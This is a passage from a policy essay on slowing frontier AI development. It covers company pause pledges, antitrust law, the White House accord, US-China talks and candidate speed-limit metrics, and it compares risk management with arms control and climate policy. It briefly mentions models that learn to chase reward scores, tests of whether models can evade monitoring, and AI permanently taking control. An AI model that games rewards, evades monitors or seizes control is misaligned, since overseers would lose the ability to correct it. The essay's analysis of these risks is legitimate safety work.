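The unconditional promises cover either inspection or short delays. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. The writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The post is harsher about the June promise, because Anthropic never has to keep it as long as one rival refuses.

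A promise to stop if rivals stop can still be useful. If every leading developer made that promise and could check on the others, they could all stop together at little risk to any of them. A company that would really stop once its rivals had stopped is in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do, rather than the prisoner's dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

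But a company that meant to keep racing would make the same promise. In the earlier example of two countries, even a country that rushes does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to urge restraint. Actions that put a company at some disadvantage are better evidence of its intentions, so letting in evaluators who can report what they find is stronger evidence than anything Anthropic said in June.

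Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when it asked for a slowdown, and a limit that froze the current order would suit the leader. Amodei's answer is that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top", though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He now wants Congress to legislate, and his proposals include mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before any leading developer uses a new model to build the next one.

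### Antitrust law

American companies that agreed to slow down together might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like one of these, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

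The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but each still has the same reason as before to keep going. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

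Commitments, duties to notify the other parties, inspections and penalties would make a pause work by getting doubtful rivals to cooperate. They would also increase the parties' legal risk, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed.

Arguing that an agreement is needed for safety may not protect it from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about a catastrophe that would fall mostly on people outside the industry. But before a company could test this, its lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

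On 18 September the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks weak if the companies only made similar statements, because a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but it shows that companies can be sued over public support for a slowdown.

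Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about some of that work, since each company can hire evaluators and delay its own training runs without permission. But a joint limit on speed probably needs the kind of legal protection Amodei requested. A promise from federal officials not to prosecute would not be enough, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

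Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Antitrust is therefore a different kind of obstacle from mistrust between states, since Congress could remove it by passing the rules that Amodei says he wants. Companies would then not need to negotiate a pause among themselves. Until that happens, companies worried about legal risk may hesitate to agree to a pause, and companies that don't want one may use antitrust law as an excuse.

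### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September the president and the heads or senior leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, set up an internal team to test those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems are fixed.

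Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to pick their auditors before those standards are set.

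Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company may develop AI. It is shallow, in the sense that Downs and his colleagues used for treaties, so full compliance would be poor evidence that companies would accept a real limit. The accord is more valuable for what it could make possible, because a company that already has independent auditors inside can prove a slowdown much sooner than one starting from nothing. But this works only if the auditors are competent and free to report bad news, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient.

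### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made two commitments on AI at the September summit in Washington between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both commitments, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither government explained which incidents would qualify or what it would have to tell the other.

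Neither commitment restricts what anyone may build, and Trump made clear that he did not want restrictions. According to CBS News, he told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". VOA, the American international broadcaster, quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

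Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records him describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" by AI. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. Only the first version would seem to cover a drone choosing a target.

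The difference matters because, as VOA reported, neither government put the understanding in writing. The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both leaders may well mean it, since neither has much to gain from a machine that starts a war on its own. For the same reason, the understanding is little evidence that they would give up something they want.

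Trump also spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that the two countries would work out together. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the same gathering in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. These statements are compatible if he will accept rules that two governments agree on and that cost little, but not an international body with power over American companies. It is unclear whether the formal dialogue held its planned November round.

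Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the two issues separate probably made the understanding easier to reach. But it also means that progress on military uses is weak evidence of whether either country would slow down, because slowing down would directly affect their competition.

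### What a speed limit would have to measure

Most proposals for international agreements to slow down AI would limit computing power, because chips are large, expensive and hard to hide. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour.

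Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and is rewarded for doing well. A model can become far more capable in this stage while its pretraining loss stays the same.

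OpenAI's models illustrate this. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (roughly, "Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"), which reports on Kaplan's article. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of a general index of AI capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
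| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Such a limit would also give developers an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

Limits on computing power could similarly miss advanced models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. California's AI safety law uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a "frontier model", so a worldwide cap at that level would not have restricted most of Anthropic's releases that year. backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that computing clusters too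 small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous systems. A reader replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and that the largest ones probably used more. That is a fair correction, but the problem would still arise later as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today.

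Kaplan would combine measures such as tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

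These measures would probably track the danger better than a count of chips, but only someone inside the company can take them. Satellites and customs records can help reveal a data centre, whereas nobody outside a laboratory can tell what share of its research its models are doing. American companies might accept evaluators with that access, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government letting American evaluators into its leading laboratories, or the reverse. The case for better measures therefore makes an agreement among American companies look more practical and one between the two countries look harder.

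### Four chief executives and Xi Jinping

Grace, who questioned the arms-race picture in her earlier essays, asked in April 2026 why this coordination problem is so difficult. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are among those who warn about AI while racing to build it. Grace asks what would stop a pause if these four met and agreed to one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating with rivals. She finds it hard to believe that they could not win over the other people they need or work out how to police a deal.

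China's leader would also have to agree, and Grace asks what people think would prevent this. Perhaps nobody can reach him, he would not listen, the other parties have nothing he wants, or he would build AI however dangerous it was to his own country. She suspects that people say "arms race" and stop thinking before they have checked whether any of these is true.

The small number of people involved should make it easier to agree to slow down. In Barrett's model of pollution treaties, a stable coalition of three countries is a failure because a hundred countries share the problem. Three companies would make up much of the AI frontier, although nobody has shown that Barrett's result applies to AI.

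One reply to Grace is that the chief executives' power depends on other people. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis command money and talent partly because people expect them to keep making progress, and they might lose both if they stopped. Musk's power depends less on others, but he also relies on investors who expect growth. This is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a weaker one to a joint pause, because investors could move their money to a rival that was still racing only if the pact left one out. A pact among the four executives Grace names would leave out Zuckerberg and everyone in China.

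The November delay was a small test of investors' patience. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news broke, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Investors can evidently tolerate a six-week delay, but they would be less willing to accept a year. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests he would feel the pressure too. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

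Other readers doubted that the four believe their own warnings, or thought that such people overrate their chances of winning, much as governments do before wars. These objections have force even if everyone involved is sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. These are mostly reasons for not wanting a pause, and they do not show that one would be impossible to arrange if the people in charge tried.

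Grace's question is still open. By September three of her four had publicly endorsed pacing, and they got as far as outside evaluators and a voluntary accord, but they have not decided to pause and then failed to do it. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, and Musk expects research to carry on as before. Since the spring, the companies have become much more willing to talk about slowing down, but how much speed they would give up has changed much less.

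Disbelief is a bigger obstacle in Washington. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Bessent does see danger in Chinese AI, but he argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. More evidence of danger could make someone with this view race harder. Grace hopes that good information would achieve much of what a treaty would, but that depends on leaders concluding that their own systems are dangerous too.

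Verification has improved most among American companies, where evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. The two countries still have no agreed way to check how fast either is developing AI. Kaplan's figures suggest that counting chips would reveal less than people had hoped.

Xi and Trump have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so finding something to offer Xi is now harder than getting access to him. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but they would speed up the AI development that a deal is supposed to slow, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the ones it is already allowed to buy. Lower tariffs would not speed up AI development, and the two governments are already bargaining over them, though neither has publicly offered to trade them for limits on AI.

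## The argument for managing risks instead of solving the coordination problem

People who doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever agree to slow AI development often conclude that it would be better to make the rivalry less dangerous than to try to end it. Others have said much the same about nuclear weapons and climate change. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Full resolution is very unlikely in the time available.
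2. Seeking it uses up effort, trust or political capital that management needs.
3. Management removes a worthwhile share of the risk.
4. So effort should move from resolution to management.

Premise 1 is not enough by itself. If seeking a full agreement took no time or resources, governments could seek one and manage the risk too, even if agreement was unlikely. Some writers defend a stronger version, in which these dangers are lasting conditions with no solution. Premise 1 would then be true no matter how much time there was.

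### Arms control instead of disarmament

The argument took its best-known form in the United States around 1960, when both superpowers were officially proposing to disarm completely but each ordered the steps so that the other would refuse. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin proposed a different aim, which Michael Krepon summarises in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Schelling and Halperin wanted rivals to cooperate to avoid wars that neither side wanted, make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limit the violence if war came. They named no final goal, because people could not unlearn how to destroy themselves and keeping that ability under control was therefore "the eternal challenge".

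Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), wanted to judge each limited arms agreement on its own merits, whereas people usually defended such agreements as steps towards disarmament. His main test was whether an agreement reduced the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. Passing this test might require fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. For example, both sides may be safer if each has missile submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate but cannot destroy the enemy's missiles.

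Schelling thought this kind of cooperation required a common interest but not trust. His examples included ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. His modern example was nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union had paused without a formal agreement. Each probably held back in part because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but in 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones.

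In 1983 six Harvard scholars made a similar case to the general public in *Living with Nuclear Weapons*. They thought humanity could keep reducing the likelihood of nuclear war but could not remove the possibility, and that hoping for a world without the weapons was a form of escapism. The writer Jonathan Schell gave the abolitionist answer a year later in *The Abolition*. He agreed that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, but he thought this knowledge made abolition possible. He argued that if every state gave up its weapons but kept the ability to rebuild them quickly, any state that cheated would soon face rearmed opponents and gain little.

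Schelling later objected that countries in such a world would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice, and that in a crisis each would fear finishing second. This objection is serious by his own 1960 test, because it restores the advantage of moving first. Schell could reply that a race to rebuild would leave weeks for diplomacy, while a missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Nobody knows which world would be safer, because rival nuclear powers have never disarmed together.

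### Wicked problems

The stronger version of the argument draws heavily on the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who distinguished "wicked" problems from "tame" ones in 1973. A tame problem can be very complicated, but people can say what would count as solving it. A wicked problem, such as urban poverty, has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on the remedy they have in mind. It also has no stopping rule, so planners never know that they have finished.

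*The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010) applied this distinction to climate change after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to replace the Kyoto Protocol. The summit produced only an accord based on voluntary commitments, to the dismay of those who expected a strong, binding pact (Earth Institute, *When High Hopes Make Little Sense*, 2010). Prins and colleagues thought Kyoto had been bound to fail because its designers had borrowed from treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear arms, which all dealt with tame problems. They described climate change as "a persistent condition that must be coped with", which people could only manage better or worse.

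Whether a problem is wicked depends partly on how much one includes in it. Prins and colleagues treat nuclear arms reductions as tame, while Schelling and Halperin thought the nuclear danger was eternal. Both can be right, because cutting an arsenal to an agreed number ends when that number is reached, while avoiding nuclear war has to continue forever. Climate policy also contains a fairly tame problem. Global temperatures should roughly stop rising once people add no more carbon dioxide to the atmosphere than they remove, so net zero emissions would be a natural stopping point, though societies would still have to live with the warming that had already happened.

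A wicked problem is also different from a coordination failure. A country with no rivals can have a wicked problem, and two countries can be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma that both fully understand. Showing that climate change is a wicked problem therefore gives only limited support to premise 1.

The philosopher Thom Brooks reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *The Real Challenge of Climate Change* (2013). The climate changed before there were people, and ice ages will presumably return whatever people do, so he infers that climate change can be managed but not solved. In *How Not to Save the Planet*, he adds that humanity can at best postpone an environmental catastrophe. But this shows only that people can't stop all climate change. Human activity causes the warming that governments negotiate over, and people could end their contribution to it, just as some diseases can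 be cured even though everyone eventually dies. Brooks does sensibly conclude that a permanent risk gives people more reason to prepare and no excuse for making it worse.

David Manheim, in a discussion of Mati Roy's *Why do we need philanthropy?* (2020), called "fixing" coordination failures "a bad and/or incoherent idea", because people have different goals and large organisations have unavoidable costs. He thought a single world government would be enormously wasteful. Roy replied that it could confine itself to global concerns, and that governments already get people to cooperate on things like roads and defence.

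Manheim is right that no institution could give everybody what they want. But fixing one coordination failure is a coherent aim even if fixing all of them is not, because people with very different goals can still prefer the same outcome to the one they reach by acting separately. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about almost everything, yet both wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

### The argument applied to AI

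In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for managing AI's risks without a global regulator, which he considers unwise and unlikely to work. He considers bans or pauses largely futile because no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance. He would rely instead on continuous communication, professional norms and limited agreements on malicious uses. He also warns that reducing one existential risk can increase another, including the risk of war. A treaty that authorised force against secret data centres, for example, might make war more likely.

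Thierer's position is well supported if he means that no major power will stop first and hope the others follow, but this reluctance is weaker evidence against a reciprocal agreement. He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. A rival could easily see this as racing, so his version of management might increase some of the danger it is supposed to contain.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour managing risks, but for different reasons, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard the more extreme catastrophes as speculative. They therefore recommend resilience measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because this would be hard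 to enforce and partly because everyone would then depend on those developers not to fail.

Unlike Thierer, they don't need premise 1. They mainly argue that a drastic agreement is unnecessary, whether or not governments could reach one. This argument depends on harm coming in stages that people can survive and learn from. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack and improve its security, but humanity could not learn from an AI system that had permanently taken control. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. If that continues, defenders may also have much less time to build resilience than the comparison with electricity suggests.

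### How well pessimists have predicted

Experts have sometimes been too pessimistic about agreements between rivals. Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) that in the mid-1980s many smart people predicted the death of arms control, including Schelling and Albert Carnesale, one of the six Harvard scholars. Schelling described the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, as the "end point of successful arms control". About two years later, in 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

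The same history supports pessimism about abolition. Nine states have nuclear weapons, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has expired, and the capability that Schelling and Halperin expected to last has lasted 65 years. Premise 1 is therefore fairly secure if "resolution" means ending the nuclear danger. But it doesn't follow that large reductions are impossible, and a pessimist who ruled out both abolition and large reductions in 1985 would have been wrong about the reductions.

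The Hartwell Paper made more specific predictions. Its reasoning starts from an identity named after the energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy.

No government will win elections by promising to shrink the population or make people poorer, so climate policy has to work on the last two factors. If the world doubled its energy use and halved its emissions, carbon per unit of energy would have to fall by 75%. Prins and colleagues thought this was impossible while clean energy cost more than fossil fuels. They proposed a low carbon tax to pay for research. They also wanted governments to promote clean energy for benefits voters would notice, such as cleaner air and secure supplies, with lower emissions as a side effect.

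Their pessimism about emissions targets looks justified. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026 that the world could no longer avoid significantly exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that the path with the smallest overshoot requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%. Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries met their pledges and then made similar efforts, warming would reach 2.6°C. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the outlook has worsened since last year because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement and estimates of past emissions were revised upward.

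Prins and colleagues were also right that price would matter enormously. In 2015 BP expected sources other than fossil fuels to produce 38% of the world's electricity by 2035. Those sources had passed 41% by 2024, according to *How they got it wrong* by ECIU, a British climate think tank. ECIU's *Ten years post-Paris* puts investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025, about twice the investment in fossil fuels.

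They were less accurate about how clean energy would become cheap. They expected voters to turn against subsidies long before subsidised technologies were large enough to matter, and they thought solar power needed a technical breakthrough. But much of the fall in solar's cost came from building more panels with government support, first in countries such as Germany and then on a huge scale in China. EPIC's *To really tackle climate change, here's what Washington needs to do* describes China's investment as a major driver. They anticipated part of this, since they said governments should act as early customers for new technologies, but they underestimated how much subsidies could achieve.

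It was probably also too dismissive of carbon prices. Prins and colleagues treated the European Union's carbon market as a failure. By 2024, emissions from the power stations, factories and other sources it covers were about half their 2005 level, though cheap renewables and other policies contributed to the fall.

The Paris Agreement is the hardest part of the record to judge. Bojanowski (2025), in *A Better Approach to Climate Policy*, defends the Hartwell Paper and argues that Paris repeats Kyoto's mistake of focusing on top-down emissions targets. But countries choose their own targets under Paris, which makes it much closer to the voluntary accord of 2009 than to Kyoto. The World Resources Institute credits this design with lowering the world's projected warming, and Climate Analytics, in *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?*, says the agreement is working, "but not nearly fast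 enough". ECIU calculates that emissions rose by 18.4% in the decade before Paris and 1.2% in the decade after it.

A comparison of two decades can't separate the effects of Paris and cheap solar panels, or show how much Paris encouraged governments to buy the panels. A reader of *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* points out that the panels became cheap after decades of public research and subsidies, generally motivated by environmental concern. Some of that concern came from the climate negotiations that Prins and colleagues wanted to replace. The record favours their emphasis on technology, but it doesn't show that the world would have done as well without the agreements.

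Their main proposal also fits badly with their claim that climate change will never be "solved". If clean energy became cheaper for every purpose, no country would gain by burning fossil fuels, and the incentive to free-ride on other countries' cuts would largely disappear. That would resolve much of the coordination problem without a universal treaty, so giving up on such a treaty does not mean giving up on a solution.

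### Whether the two aims compete

Premise 2 is plausible when the same people have to do both jobs. A foreign ministry has a limited number of AI experts, and a president has limited political capital. The two aims can also require opposite policies. Someone who wants to abolish nuclear weapons has a reason to oppose new missile submarines, while someone following Schelling may welcome them on both sides.

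Prins and colleagues complain that under Kyoto, policymakers saw adaptation as a consequence of failing to cut emissions, and so as something to avoid. But societies are never perfectly suited even to the climate they have, so flood defences and drought-resistant crops would have been useful anyway. The hope of a solution appears to have delayed these measures.

American arms control suggests that the aims often coexist. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side as purposes of negotiation. It argues that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, and its main example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions the common belief that American policy was based on Schelling's idea of stability. If governments have mixed motives, a treaty can attract support from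 people who want disarmament and from people who think it is a fantasy.

Limited agreements can also make deeper ones easier to reach. The ABM Treaty led to a permanent commission for compliance disputes, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's spy satellites. Later treaties that required reductions used similar arrangements. Gorbachev probably did more than these arrangements to bring about the reductions of 1987, but he and Reagan had earlier agreements to build on. AI companies' new outside evaluators could similarly make deeper agreements on AI easier to reach.

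Managing the risk of nuclear weapons seems to require the hope of eliminating them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits their spread partly in exchange for the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Krepon doubts that the world can eliminate nuclear weapons, but he thinks moving in that direction helps hold the treaty together. If the nuclear powers announced that they had stopped trying, the treaty's other members would have less reason to keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

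Roy's essay, which calls the choice "to patch or to fix", suggests when premise 2 should count most. If a catastrophe is imminent, there may be no time to reform the institutions that neglect it. If only a few neglected dangers matter, working on each one directly may take fewer resources than reforming institutions, though better institutions could help with many dangers at once. By this reasoning, someone who expects superintelligence within three years has a better case for patching than someone worried about the next two centuries.

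Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because it also depends on what additional effort would achieve. Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, which a full agreement would eliminate. Ten more diplomats could raise the chance of that agreement from 2% to 3%, which would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If they could instead set up a crisis hotline that cut the risk from 10% to 9.8%, they should work on the hotline. But if a good hotline already existed and they could only improve it enough to cut the risk to 9.95%, they should work on the agreement, even though the negotiations would probably still fail.

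### Whether management works, and moral hazard

Premise 3 requires a reduction in risk to be real and to last, apart from the large question of how much it is worth over time. The premise is easiest to defend for climate change, where less warming means less harm. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so avoiding those emissions has some value even if nothing else goes well.

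Management of nuclear weapons is harder to assess. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but the world could have managed the danger badly and been lucky for eighty years. Schelling warned that good measures become obsolete, so anyone who relies on temporary measures instead of a permanent solution has to keep renewing them. A satellite that reassures both sides by giving warning of an attack may, a year later, help an attacker choose targets. By the time negotiators have agreed on which missiles to ban, new evidence may show that they chose the wrong ones.

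Managing risks can also encourage the behaviour that creates them. Economists call this moral hazard, and the standard example is a person who takes less care because insurance will pay for the damage. Al Gore expressed a similar fear in 1992 when he described faith in adapting to climate change as a kind of laziness.

Moral hazard has to be strong to cancel the benefit completely. Suppose that management removes a share *m* of the harm from each unit of dangerous behaviour, and that people respond by increasing the behaviour by a share *h*. The harm that remains is

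(1 − *m*)(1 + *h*)

times what it was before, so management makes things worse only if *h* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If it halves the harm, the dangerous behaviour would have to more than double. If it removes only 20%, an increase of more than 25% is enough, so weak protection that people overestimate is the most worrying kind.

Most experiments on climate policy have found little moral hazard among ordinary people. In a German study by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), more than 650 participants could pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere offset more than the others. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found little evidence that learning about adaptation made Americans less supportive of emissions cuts. However, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that Americans who read about technologies that remove carbon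 dioxide from the air saw climate change as less threatening, which slightly weakened their support for cutting emissions.

Fear of moral hazard can do damage too. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) ran a game in which one player decided whether to use geoengineering and the others decided how much to contribute to preventing a disaster. The others kept contributing when the first player used geoengineering. But players in the first role expected the others to stop, and so often refused to use it, which left everyone worse off.

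These studies are reassuring about citizens but offer little evidence about governments, which can use future technology in their plans as a reason to delay. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century, or about eight years of emissions, and it is uncertain whether anyone can do this. A minister who counts on this removal can postpone unpopular cuts and will be out of office if the technology fails. Climate Analytics raised a related worry in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), complaining that an earlier UNEP report contained little about phasing out fossil fuels.

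Nuclear deterrence may also create moral hazard. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. Some scholars think its generals felt free to do so because they expected Pakistan's nuclear weapons to keep India from responding with a full-scale war. Others doubt that nuclear weapons influenced the decision much, and one war isn't enough evidence to show whether deterrence encourages such risk-taking.

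With AI, the people who build the safeguards also decide how fast to develop the technology. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he is confident that companies can build advanced AI safely. That is reasonable if the safeguards are as good as he thinks. But if the safeguards remove only a small part of the danger and lead companies to move much faster, the companies could take more risk than they would have without them.

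## How much a partial reduction in risk is worth

A crisis hotline or a treaty between two countries might halve the chance of a catastrophe this year without ending the underlying rivalry. The value of this reduction depends on how the danger changes afterwards and whether someone outside the arrangement can cause the same catastrophe.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before. If the rate is *h* a year and never changes, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so even a small yearly risk becomes a large one over a long enough period.

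| Yearly rate | Catastrophe within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Cutting the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% removes about half of the total risk over a decade, just over a third over a century and almost none over a millennium. If the annual risk stays constant at any level above zero, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually.

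If a 1% annual rate instead halves every 20 years, each 20-year period adds about half as much danger as the one before, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 75%. If the rate halves only every 50 years, that chance is 49%. Starting at 0.5% rather than 1% would raise the 75% to 87%, and so would halving the rate every 10 years rather than every 20, so lowering today's risk and speeding up its decline can be equally good.

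The rate also has to keep falling. If it levels off at 0.1% a year, humanity faces a 63% chance of catastrophe in every thousand years after that. Managing the risk can therefore be enough in the long run only if the management keeps improving, which is hard because, as Schelling warned, good measures become obsolete.

Temporary measures are worth most when the danger is temporary too. Suppose an agreement halves a 1% annual risk of catastrophe for ten years and then collapses. If the risk returns to 1% a year, the agreement lowers the total risk over the century only from 63.4% to 61.5%. If the danger would have ended after those ten years anyway, the agreement lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 4.9%.

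### Existential security and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential security as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of his book *The Precipice*, quotes his main example. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be over 90%. Ord compares the total risk humanity can accept to a budget that each generation should use sparingly.

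Ord thinks a constant effort might be enough to keep lowering the risk every century. Institutions and knowledge built now would still help later, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may eventually run out. The risk also doesn't have to fall forever if the future has an end. *What is existential security* calculates that a steady yearly risk of one in 100 trillion would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

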